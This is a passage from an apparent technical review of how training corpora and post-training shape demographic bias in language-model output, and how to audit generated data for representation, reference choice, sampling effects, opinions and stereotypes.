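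This is what the mechanism predicts, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers inferred memorisation from the documents in Dolma, and never removed those documents to see whether the dish disappeared from the model's answers. Their test also can't count rice as memorised for any one culture if pages about dozens of cultures mention it, even though rice is a sensible guess for what neighbours from many cultures eat for dinner. Among n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above their average, so an item that the model gave to exactly six or seven cultures can never reach the threshold of 2.6. A separate rule covers items given to five or fewer, but the gap at six and seven makes the 46% and 26% somewhat too low.

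### From Dolma to OLMo 7B

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of a corpus with a model's default output, and it uses the same model and corpus. It starts with 220 occupations and samples 100,000 Dolma documents for each, then counts how often female words (such as "she" or "mother") and male words appear in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations were linked more with women than with men. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

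They then generated text with three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version further trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Each version received 23 prompts per occupation, of which 13 were neutral, 5 flattering and 5 unflattering. The researchers generated 50 responses to each prompt with each version at each of four sampling settings, for a total of 3,036,000 responses. They classified a response as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if it contained male words and no female ones, and discarded the rest.

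The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma across all prompts and sampling settings. Occupations with a low share of women in Dolma also had a low share in the output. After the two kinds of post-training, the correlation was only moderate to low.

To measure the change in women's share, the researchers use a score that they call amplification. Let TSₒ be the percentage of women for occupation o in the training data, and GPₒ the percentage in the generated text. The score is the average, over all occupations, of

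GPₒ − TSₒ.

If women make up 30% of the engineers in the corpus and 22% of those in the output, the score for engineers is 22 − 30 = −8 percentage points. Thaler and colleagues report an average of −8.52 for the base model, +10.53 for the fine-tuned version and +27.12 for the version trained on pairs as well. (The plain means of their figures for 22 occupational sectors are a little different, at −7.3, +12.7 and +33.2, but have the same signs.)

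This score tracks only women's share, so its sign is easy to misread. The paper defines positive values as the model amplifying the bias and negative values as the model reducing it. By that definition, the engineers' −8 would count as a reduction in bias, even though women were already scarce among engineers and became scarcer. The table compares the score with the change in how far women's share is from 50% for four invented occupations.

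| Women in the corpus | Women in the output | Amplification score | Change in distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | −8 | 8 points further |
| 80% | 90% | +10 | 10 points further |
| 10% | 20% | +10 | 10 points closer |
| 30% | 75% | +45 | 5 points further |

Averaging makes the problem worse. If a model raises women's share of nurses by 10 points and lowers their share of carpenters by 10 points, it has strengthened both stereotypes, but its average score is zero. Thaler and colleagues correctly conclude from their own result that the base model worsened the underrepresentation of women, but anyone reusing the score needs to check which groups were underrepresented to begin with.

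The average distance from equal shares can also mislead. On this measure, 0 means equal shares and 0.5 means that every occupation has only one gender. In the same study, Dolma and the final version of the model both score 0.25, but Dolma has too few women in most occupations, while the final version writes about women more often than labour statistics would suggest. Reporting the plain percentages for each occupation avoids both problems.

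Some of the −8.52 may come from the counting method. Suppose that 30% of the gendered words in the responses are female, as in the corpus, and that every response contains two such words, chosen independently. Then 49% of the responses contain only male words, 9% contain only female words, and the researchers discard the other 42%. Women's share of the classified responses is 9/58, or 15.5%, even though the share of female words is the same as in the corpus. Real responses usually keep to one person, so the distortion would be much smaller, but it would always understate the share of the less common gender. The study describes the corpus count differently, as a count within single sentences.

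The rise after post-training is also hard to interpret, because the prompts changed along with the model. The base model can only continue a text, so it received openings such as "The [occupation] works". The other versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". The average score differs by more than 35 points between the base model and the final version, and it is unknown how much of that difference comes from the change in prompts.

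The post-training data offer a partial explanation. The example answers used for fine-tuning were split 61% male to 39% female, a smaller imbalance than in Dolma. In the pairs of answers, the preferred answers had a smaller male surplus (12.8%) than the rejected ones (20.4%), so training the model towards the preferred answers may have led it to write about women more often. But the fine-tuning data don't match the model's output in every sector. They linked installation and repair slightly more with women (52%), yet this was the only sector in which women appeared less often in the fine-tuned model's text than in Dolma.

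### Olmo 3 leans the other way

Gadhia and colleagues found evidence that scarcity in the corpus does not lead directly to scarcity in the output. If it did, newer models trained on similar web text should also write about too few women, but Olmo 3 tended to write about too many. Besides the narratives with a stated gender, the researchers generated 9,600 in which the model had to choose the worker's gender. Even the base model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. Among the 15 occupations that the researchers studied closely, the exceptions were the most male-dominated ones.

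Post-training pushed the model further in the same direction. Compared with the base model, the odds that a narrative was about a woman (narratives about women divided by narratives about men) were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on pairs, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about 40 women in every 100 narratives for an occupation, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 68. Most of the increase came with the first stage. The later increases are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 after the first stage and 2.14 to 4.62 after the last).

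The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift, since they have only a small surplus of female words and mention mostly men in most occupations. To count those mentions, though, the researchers classified the text of users' requests, while fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write the answers. If the answers include more women than the requests do, the count would have missed it. The researchers also didn't count genders in the pre-training corpus, so their study can't show whether the base model's preference for women matches that corpus.

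The two base models gave conflicting results on the same question, and one possible reason is that their prompts differed. OLMo 7B received a few words, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The Olmo 3 base model received a paragraph that described a writing exercise and included the instruction to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". Mentioning gender and ethnicity may lead the model to imitate text whose writers chose characters with diversity in mind. Other details in the prompt did change the results, since the odds that the worker was a woman doubled when the prompt said the worker had attended university.

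The training data are another possible reason. The Olmo 3 base model had already been through midtraining, much of it on synthetic text. If some of that text came from assistants that tend to write about women, the base model could have picked up the same tendency. This is only a guess, because nobody has counted the genders in the midtraining data. The counting methods also differ. Thaler and colleagues matched words and discarded mixed responses, while Gadhia and colleagues had a second model read and classify each narrative.

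Running both sets of prompts on both base models would separate some of these explanations. If OLMo 7B also wrote mainly about women when given the longer prompt, the wording would be responsible. If both models kept their preferences under both sets of prompts, the corpora would be the most likely cause, though the two models also differ in design and training.

The studies disagree about how often women appear, but they agree about the order of the occupations. In Olmo 3, the odds that a secretary is a woman are 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter are 0.006 times those for an artist. Post-training made women more common without removing this pattern. Correlations can't detect such a general rise. If women's shares of carpenters, surgeons and nurses were 5%, 15% and 75% in a corpus and 25%, 35% and 95% in the output, the correlation would be 1, even though the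 model had added 20 percentage points to every occupation. The strong correlation in OLMo 7B is therefore good evidence that the model learned which jobs the corpus associates with women, but weaker evidence about how many women the model will write about.

### When the prompt states the gender

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how varied the narratives were. They converted each narrative into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between narratives from the same prompt. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. They should have been less varied if scarce text about women led to generic writing about them.

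This gap reversed after post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers made the narratives about men 0.99 standard deviations more varied, but those about women only 0.27 more varied. After each of the next two stages, the narratives about men were still more varied than the base model's (by 0.69 and 0.84), while those about women did not differ significantly from the base model's. Combined with the original gap, these figures imply that the narratives about women were 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations less varied than those about men at each of the three stages.

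Post-training therefore introduced this difference, and a shortage of text in the pre-training corpus can't be the whole explanation. The gap didn't appear when the model chose the gender itself. So if a developer balances a dataset by asking for 500 women surgeons, their biographies may be more alike than the men's. The result comes from one family of models with seven billion parameters, and the measure doesn't capture whether the missing variety would have been useful.

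### Retraining on an altered corpus

To show that the corpus causes the bias, researchers have to change the corpus, keep everything else the same and train again. Biderman and colleagues did this for pronouns. They took four of their models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of training with every masculine pronoun changed to a feminine one. For one model, they also repeated the last 21% this way. The models otherwise saw the same documents in the same order, so the pronouns were the only planned difference.

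The models became less likely to match pronouns to occupations in the stereotypical way. The largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on a second test, which measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype, although the results were noisy. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

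This is clear evidence that pronoun frequencies can cause a bias. But the change was extreme, since it removed "he" entirely from the final stretch of training. The experiment doesn't show how much of a model's bias comes from an ordinary ratio of two or three to one, or whether the effect would be as strong if the altered text came early and normal text followed.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change to the training data of two OLMo 2 models. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he", and asked the model which worker the pronoun referred to. They selected the occupations for which the model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other. Then they swapped the stereotypical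 pronouns in training documents that mention those occupations, and retrained the models on a short early stretch of the data.

Bias fell in both models. It fell when the researchers changed "he" to "she" in documents about male-dominated occupations, and when they changed "she" to "he" in documents about female-dominated ones. Because both changes reduced bias, it is unlikely that feminine pronouns lower the score for some unrelated reason. The researchers ran every condition three times because identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread across many processors. With only one run per condition, they could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the corpus.

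Their experiments on facts show that counting the documents that mention two terms together can miss other sources of a model's knowledge. When they removed the documents that mention both terms of a fact, such as France and Paris, the models learned fewer of those facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the researchers removed every document that mentions either term, which meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. The remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training or from connections across several documents. A link between surgeons and men could also survive after someone balanced all the documents that mention a surgeon and a pronoun together.

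Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. By this definition, the corpus can be a cause without being the only one, and finding an effect doesn't show that the corpus accounts for most of the bias.

### Training from scratch on balanced text

Both pronoun experiments began with partly trained models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) instead trained small models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which words for men are twice as common as words for women (2.07% against 1.03%). For every sentence containing a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed. This balanced the corpus and made it about 59% larger.

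Enlarging the corpus might change the bias even without balancing it, so the researchers trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates added. Across 16 standard models, those that performed better on language tests also tended to be more biased (a correlation of 0.753), so a change to the corpus could appear to reduce bias merely by making the model worse. The random duplicates lowered performance as much as the balanced text did, but reduced bias only slightly. The balanced text kept bias from growing as it normally did during training. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

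The same researchers then removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the original corpus, and bias fell significantly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. This is evidence that slanted text contributes to bias separately from scarcity. They also had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences, which reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewritten sentences may have carried the larger model's style and biases into the corpus.

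These models are encoders, which fill in hidden words and don't write narratives. The bias score also averages two general tests that cover race and religion as well as gender. Trhlik and colleagues found that one of their small models responded to various treatments much like BERT, a larger encoder. They recommend using small models to find promising treatments and larger ones to confirm them.

Adding reversed sentences also changes two things at once. Pairing "He is a surgeon" with "She is a surgeon", and "She is a nurse" with "He is a nurse", makes women as common as men in the whole corpus and links every occupation equally with both. The experiment can't show which change reduced the bias. A developer who simply collected more text about women might balance the overall numbers without balancing the occupations, particularly if much of the new text was about nurses.

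### What would show that the corpus is the cause

Thaler and colleagues analysed free text without changing the corpus. The experiments that changed the corpus tested the model by having it choose between words or sentences. The missing experiment would change a group's share of the corpus, retrain the model, and have it write the kind of data that a developer wants.

For the surgeons, a researcher could first count the women and men in the text the model was trained on, including midtraining data and repeated pages. The researcher would then train three models on this text, replacing the same unrelated pages with additional real biographies of women surgeons for the first model, additional biographies of women nurses for the second, and other unrelated pages for the third. All three models would write biographies from the same prompts at the same temperature, and the researcher would count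 the genders the same way as in the training text.

If adding biographies of women surgeons increased the number of women surgeons in the output, but adding biographies of women nurses did not, the shortage of text about women surgeons would be a cause. If both had the same effect, the model would be responding to the number of women in the corpus overall. If neither had an effect, something else would have to explain the bias. Adding different amounts of text, for example to raise women's share of the surgeons to 20%, 35% and 50%, would show whether the effect is large enough to matter at realistic levels. Repeating each run would show whether the effect exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

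Testing the other two parts of the claim requires changing something other than the number of women surgeons in the pre-training data. To find out whether scarcity makes text about a group generic, the researcher would add varied text about the group and then name the group in the prompt. To find out whether slanted descriptions cause a stereotype, they would rewrite the descriptions without changing the number of people in each group.

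All the models would also have to go through the same post-training, because most people generate data with an assistant. In Olmo 3, the later training stages made women more common and created a difference in variety that the base model didn't have. So a corpus could cause bias in a base model and still have little influence on the data that its assistant writes.

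## Measuring whom the model writes about and whose views it gives

Anyone who can use a generator can measure whom it writes about by default, even when the corpus is secret. They ask for many texts without naming a group, count who appears in them, and compare the counts with a reference. Each step can distort the result.

### How to run the audit

The prompt should name no group and otherwise match the prompts that will produce the training data. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, did this with five models from 2023. They wrote 100 prompts about American students, workers, friends, siblings and couples, such as a request for a very short story about two romantic partners on a date. They collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model, or 500,000 in total.

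An audit needs a large sample because the counts vary by chance. If a model makes half of its surgeons women, 95% of samples of 30 biographies will contain between about 32% and 68% women. With 1,000 biographies, the range is about 47% to 53%. An audit also needs several wordings of the prompt, because even a thousand answers to one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt.

The next step is to label the group in each text. Shieh and colleagues took gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "husband". For race they used first names, because 90.9% of the characters had no surname. Few names belong to only one race, so they counted each name fractionally, using 27.4 million Florida voters who had stated their race. The share of a race among n characters is

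p(race) = (1/n) Σ P(race | nameᵢ),

where P(race | nameᵢ) is the fraction of people with the i-th character's name who belong to that race. Each Maria, for example, adds 0.723 to the count of Latino characters. This avoids forcing an ambiguous name into one category, but it blurs the result. Only 74.9% of the people called Sarah are White, so a model that called every character Sarah would appear to write about a fairly diverse population.

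Labelling errors matter most for small groups. Suppose a labelling program recognises a fraction a of the texts that are about women, and wrongly labels a fraction b of the other texts as being about women. If the true share of women is p, the measured share is

m = ap + b(1 − p), and therefore p = (m − b) / (a − b).

Suppose a program labels 95% of women correctly (a), mislabels 10% of everyone else as women (b), and the true share of women (p) is 10%. The measured share is then 18.5%, nearly double the true share, even though the program is right about 90% of the time. To correct the figure, an auditor can label a few hundred texts by hand, estimate a and b from them, and solve for p. This correction fails for very rare groups. In most of the models that Shieh and colleagues tested, fewer than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns, so a program that misread one in every 200 other characters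 as non-binary would at least double the count.

Some texts contain no evidence of the group, and the result can depend on how the auditor counts them. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports the gender of animal characters in 23,800 stories by six models. In 57.2% of the stories, the model avoided giving the animal a gender or called it "it". The animal was masculine in 9,673 stories and feminine in 513. Stories with a feminine animal therefore make up 2.2% of the total, and those with a masculine animal 41%. Among only the stories with a gendered animal, the shares are 5.0% and 95%. An audit should report both sets of percentages, along with the number of texts it couldn't label.

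### Measuring the distance from a reference

The representation ratio compares one group's share of the generated text with its share of the reference. A ratio of 1 means that the shares match, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the group appears half as often as it should by that reference. The total variation distance summarises all the groups in one number. If pᵢ is the reference share of group i and qᵢ is its generated share, the distance is

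TVD = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

It runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for shares with no overlap. The table gives an invented example with four groups.

| Group | Reference share | Generated share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79% | 1.32 |
| B | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| C | 9% | 3% | 0.33 |
| D | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The differences are 19, 12, 6 and 1 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 19 points (0.19). Of every 100 generated people, 19 would have to change groups for the shares to match. No combination of groups can be off by more than 19 points, which is how far B, C and D together fall short.

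Group D has disappeared from the generated text, but this hardly affects the distance. If D had its proper 1%, taken from A, the distance would fall only from 0.19 to 0.18. D's ratio of 0, however, makes the absence clear. Ratios can be too sensitive for tiny groups, since a few texts can move them from 0 to 2. Reporting both the distance and each group's ratio covers both cases.

A sample also differs from its reference by chance, and this difference grows with the number of groups. Song and Hong (2026) simulated this difference for 204 combinations of sex, age and province in South Korea in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*. When they drew a million people at random from the official figures, the sample's average distance from them was 0.0051. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the distance for 10,000 people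 would be about 0.05, and finding that distance in an audit of 10,000 texts would not be evidence of bias.

### Choosing the reference

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0% of these jobs and make up 49.8% of the US population, and an equal split would give them 50%. All six models overrepresent women by all three standards, but the degree varies. The lowest figure, 77%, is 2.3 times women's share of the jobs and 1.5 times their share of the population. If a model made 40% of its executives women, they would be overrepresented relative to the workforce but underrepresented relative to the population or an equal split.

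Zheng and colleagues argue that an auditor has to justify a reference before using it as a standard. They separate four decisions: what the audit measures and why, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which statistics describe them. For invented characters in a named country, they count all residents equally, so the reference for every occupation is each group's share of the country's population.

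They reject workforce figures for this purpose because unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination helped to produce them. Accurate figures about who holds a job don't show who should appear in stories about it. Workforce figures would be a suitable reference for simulating the workforce. They also see a problem with giving every category an equal share, because the result depends on the choice of categories. If the categories are Christians, Muslims and Hindus, each religion gets a third. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises the combined Christian share to a half.

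The reference that Zheng and colleagues chose also has a weakness. A country's residents include children and retired people, so matching their ages regardless of occupation would require some of the surgeons to be children. The researchers avoid this problem by not auditing age. They also accept that another purpose may justify another reference. For a developer generating biographies to train a recruiter's classifier, the most relevant population may be the surgeons whose pages the recruiter will search. The developer may still want a higher share of women in the training data than in that population, so the target for a dataset can differ from the reference for an audit.

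Song and Hong's study shows how much the choice of reference matters even when everyone agrees to use official population figures. They examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, NVIDIA's dataset of one million invented people. Each person's sex, age and province came from a statistical model fitted to official data, and a language model wrote only the descriptions. The dataset therefore can't show what a language model does by default, but it is a good test of the measurement because its makers tried to match the population.

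The distance between the dataset's million records and South Korea's resident register for April 2026, the month of the dataset's release, is 0.0181. So no subgroup's share is off by more than 1.81 percentage points, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. When the same records are compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, the limit is 0.56 points, about the margin of error of a survey of 30,000 people.

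The references differ in whom they count and when. The register includes Koreans living abroad, while this census count leaves them out, and neither includes foreign residents. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the population shares in the register changed by 0.0160, more than twice the distance between the dataset and the January 2025 register (0.0075). The dataset's share of people aged 70 and over is 1.13 points too low compared with the April 2026 figures, but almost matches the January 2025 figures. An auditor who used only the later figures might conclude that the generation method neglects old people. Song and Hong couldn't identify which statistics NVIDIA had used, and they recommend that anyone publishing such a dataset state the source, date and population definition.

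A close match on these three attributes doesn't guarantee a match on others. An earlier audit by Bae, which Song and Hong cite, found mismatches in combinations of attributes that the dataset's makers had treated as unrelated. A generator's default output could also include the right number of women and of people over 50, but make nearly all of the people over 50 men.

### How sampling settings can shrink a minority

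The people who appear in generated text depend on the sampling settings as well as on the model. As with the surgeon's pronoun, a temperature T below 1 makes the less likely word rarer, and always taking the likeliest word removes it. Suppose that the next word decides whether a character belongs to a minority, with a probability of 20% for the minority and 80% for the majority. Raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling, as before, gives at T = 0.7

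0.2^(1/0.7) / (0.2^(1/0.7) + 0.8^(1/0.7)) = 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.727) ≈ 0.12.

The minority's share falls from 20% to about 12%, and to 6% at T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 raises the share, to 28% at T = 1.5. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which can remove a rare group even at T = 1.

The calculation holds for a single choice between two tokens, but a character's group may depend on several choices. If a character belongs to a small group only when the model picks two options that each have a 20% probability, such as a small country and then a woman's name, the group's share is 4% at T = 1. At T = 0.7 it is about 1.5%, because the lower temperature makes both options less likely.

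A lower temperature can also increase a minority's share. Suppose a model naming a surgeon gives "Sarah" a probability of 30% and seven men's names 10% each. At T = 1, 30% of the surgeons are women. At T = 0.5, the model squares each probability, giving 0.09 for Sarah and 0.01 for each man's name. After rescaling, 56% of the surgeons are women. If the model always picks the most likely name, every surgeon is called Sarah. The women's share grows because their probability is concentrated in one name, while the men's is spread over seven.

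Models concentrate on a few names. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 of the 66 main characters in stories about older adults from Google's Gemini 3 Flash were called Arthur. An auditor therefore can't work out the effect of temperature from a group's overall share. The practical solution is to run the audit with the same settings as the real generation, then repeat it at a temperature of 1 to see how much of the imbalance the settings cause.

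### Women, men and animals

Like Olmo 3, the six models that Zheng and colleagues tested wrote about women more often than expected from labour statistics. Samples of 30 are small, but a model that wrote about men and women equally often would almost never produce 77% women by chance.

The models' animal stories in *Neutrality Bites*, by contrast, contain far more masculine animals than feminine ones. GPT-5.1 made the animal masculine in 65.2% of its stories and feminine in 1.8%, while people who completed similar stories made it masculine in 39.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it masculine in 34.3% and feminine in 3.8%. Post-training may have taught the models to write about women in professional roles without changing how they write about animals. Nobody has tested this directly, but the contrast is a good reason to audit each kind of text that a dataset will contain.

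Results also vary widely between models given identical prompts. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the person behind each set, stating the person's age, gender, race, religion, politics, sexual orientation, job and location. The questions covered habits and feelings, such as whether the person was talkative or often lonely. The table shows percentages of the invented people, averaged over ten runs.

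| Model | Women | Non-binary | White | Progressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 29.2 | 99.0 | 34.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 3.2 | 62.0 | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 65.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 37.2 | 42.9 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, described a White heterosexual man every time. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote mostly about women, and more than a quarter of the people GPT-4o described were non-binary. These models learned from broadly similar web text, so much of the variation probably comes from post-training and model size.

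It is unclear what share of women this experiment's results should be compared with. The questionnaire answers came from GPT-4o, which had been imitating a group of Spanish students, 79% of whom were women. If the answers contained some sign of gender, 88% women would be close to correct and 22% would be far too low. If they contained none, the share of women in the population would be a better reference. The Llama 3.2 3B result would look wrong against either reference.

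### Race, age and place

Audits have found more consistent results for race than for gender. In the model-generated stories that Shieh and colleagues studied, White characters made up between 71.0% and 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and topic. Their median representation ratio relative to the US census ranged from 1.25 for stories about school to 1.34 for stories about work. Every minority had a ratio below 1, from 0.66 for Pacific Islanders down to 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, both in stories about work. The figures for these two groups are less certain because the voter records don't list them separately, so the researchers estimated them from names on Wikipedia.

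Fractional counting probably makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. If every character in a set of stories were named Sarah or John, this method would count between 74.9% and 88.0% of them as White, which is close to what the researchers measured. By their count, the models' stories therefore included minorities only slightly more often than that set would.

Overall totals can also conceal the roles people play. Half of the prompts asked for one character with more power than the other, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. In the stories about school, the name Maria appeared 550 times when the prompt gave neither character more power. When one character had more power, Maria was the star 364 times and the struggling student 13,580 times. A count over all the stories would suggest that the models include plenty of Latino students. An audit of composition should therefore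 count each role separately.

In Amidei and colleagues' experiment, no more than 1% of the people each model wrote about were Black. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote about people who weren't White, and 34.8% of the people it wrote about were Asian. None of the models wrote about any Muslims or Jews.

These two studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues tested current models on race, religion and sexual orientation, but the prompts behind these figures required the model to state each attribute, so the results don't describe default output. The models' choices were far from the population's shares, at 0.508 to 0.606 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. All six models were somewhat closer to equal shares for every category, at 0.462 to 0.558. This would happen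 if the models chose small groups more often than the population figures would suggest when told to state these attributes. Comparing the models with equal shares instead of population shares changed the divergence for a typical combination of country, role and format by about 0.3, upwards in some cases and downwards in others.

Sojib and colleagues studied age in newer models. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B for stories about 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, debt and making friends. For 198 of the stories, the prompt mentioned only "a person". The main characters in these stories had a median age of 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Just 15 were 60 or older, all of them in stories by Gemini. Even in stories about saving for the future, the median age was 26.

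The researchers didn't compare these ages with a population, but Song and Hong's figures allow a rough comparison. Among South Korean adults, 29% are under 40, 37% are between 40 and 59, and 34% are older. In the stories, the shares are about 86%, 6% and 8%, which gives a total variation distance of roughly 0.57. That is about 30 times the larger of the two figures for the Korean dataset, although the stories aren't set in South Korea.

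Only 24% of the stories stated the character's age. For the rest, a second language model estimated it from clues such as a career or grandchildren. A stereotype that people starting new jobs are young could affect both the stories and the estimates, but the median was also 30 in the stories that stated an age. The prompts also asked for a story "for" a person, who could be the intended reader rather than the character.

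Sojib and colleagues also requested stories for "a younger adult" and "an older adult", and the median ages were 23 and 72. A developer who tried to balance a dataset by using these two phrases equally often would still have hardly anyone in middle age. Asking for specific ages would avoid this.

Age and gender can also be linked. In *Nature* in 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues reported that when ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. A dataset of such résumés could contain equal numbers of men and women and still teach a hiring model that senior candidates are men. An auditor has to count combinations of age and gender, such as women over 50, to find this.

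There is less evidence about places, but it is consistent. The models that Amidei and colleagues studied put most of the people they generated in large American cities such as Chicago and New York, and London was the only exception. The prompts were in English and named no country. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in data generated to train text classifiers. With simple prompts, ChatGPT set most of its news articles in North America and very few in Africa. For race and place, default output therefore resembles the imbalance in the corpora, where American websites and White-aligned English predominate, but none of these audits traced the output to a corpus.

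A generation pipeline can override all of these defaults. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) created 1.4 million artificial medical, legal and personal records. Models tend to produce generic text when asked for such records directly, so the researchers first built a profile for each person, starting with a first name from the US government's list of baby names. Of the people profiled, 59% are female, 95% are not American and the most common ethnicity is South Asian. The researchers attribute the high proportion of non-Americans to the diversity of the names. If their program drew rare names as often as common ones, that would help to explain it. They drew all ages with equal probability, so the age gap in Sojib and colleagues' stories couldn't arise.

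Their records also show that the labels a model supplies can be inconsistent. The ethnicities include "European", which refers to a region, and "Black", which refers to appearance. Someone would have to sort these labels into consistent categories before comparing them with a census.

### Whose opinions appear

Li and colleagues' claim about majority-aligned responses applies to opinions as well as characters. A dataset can include people from every group and still give them all the same views. To measure whose views a model gives, researchers usually ask it multiple-choice questions from an existing survey and compare its answers with each group's.

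Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement, and a model agrees in 65% of its answers. The total variation distance is 0.05 from the first country and 0.25 from the second, so the model's answers are closer to the first country's. The comparison has to use the whole distribution of answers, because a model that agreed every time would match the most common answer in the first country but leave out the 30% who disagree. Sampling at a low temperature can produce this result even when the model gives both answers a reasonable probability.

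Santurkar and colleagues made such a comparison for 60 groups of Americans in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The models reflected the views of widowed people and people aged 65 and over especially poorly. Post-training had moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. These people aren't the majority of Americans, so "majority-aligned" is a poor description of the result. They may be a majority of those who write online or of those who rated the models' answers, but a survey comparison can't establish either.

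In the same year, Durmus and colleagues extended the method to many countries, using questions from two international surveys. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to those of people there, but sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably make the answers resemble those of people who speak the language, so a developer who generates data in Turkish can't assume it will reflect the opinions of Turkish speakers.

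Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show whose opinions current models give. Amidei and colleagues' evidence on the politics of people invented by models is a little more recent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made most of their characters centrists and almost none conservatives, while the two Llama models made a third or more of theirs conservative. But a character that a model labels "conservative" might still express opinions that few conservatives hold.

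Survey answers are also a fragile measure. Song and Hong cite research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showing that models' answers change with the order and labels of the options. An auditor can reduce this problem by shuffling the options and averaging the results. Amidei and colleagues point to another problem, which shuffling doesn't fix. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires when they could tell that they were taking a test.

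A multiple-choice answer may also differ from what the model writes in an essay, a product review or a conversation, which are the kinds of text that end up in training data. A more direct audit would prompt the generator for such texts on disputed subjects without suggesting a position. People from several groups could then label the opinion in each text, and the auditor could compare the results with survey answers to the same question. This takes more work than a multiple-choice test, but it measures the opinions a model would be trained on.

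## Checking the quality of text about minority groups and its stereotypes

A developer who finds too few women among the generated surgeons can generate 500 biographies of women surgeons and 500 of men, but the two sets may not be equally good. If 20% of the women's biographies actually describe nurses or physiotherapists, and only 2% of the men's do, a classifier trained on these texts has 400 usable examples of women surgeons and 490 of men. An auditor can look for such differences by checking whether the facts and labels are right, whether the texts about a group vary as much as they should, whether members of the group find the texts authentic, and whether the texts repeat stereotypes.

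### How praise can stereotype

Suppose the developer asks for a biography of "a surgeon" and another of "a Black woman surgeon", and receives these two invented texts:

> Daniel Reed is a vascular surgeon at a teaching hospital in Leeds. He trained in Glasgow, has repaired more than 600 aortic aneurysms, and leads a trial of a new graft for blocked arteries.

> Grace Mensah is an inspiring surgeon whose warmth touches everyone she meets. Proud of her heritage, she overcame many obstacles with quiet strength and resilience, and she is a devoted mother and a role model for her community.

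The second biography contains only praise, but it leaves out where Mensah trained, what she operates on and what she has achieved. Apart from the word "surgeon", nothing in it would help a classifier identify her profession. A real surgeon might choose to describe herself this way, so one such biography is weak evidence of a stereotype. If 300 of 500 biographies of Black women surgeons mention resilience, but only 10 of 500 biographies of other surgeons do, the generator is repeating a stereotype.

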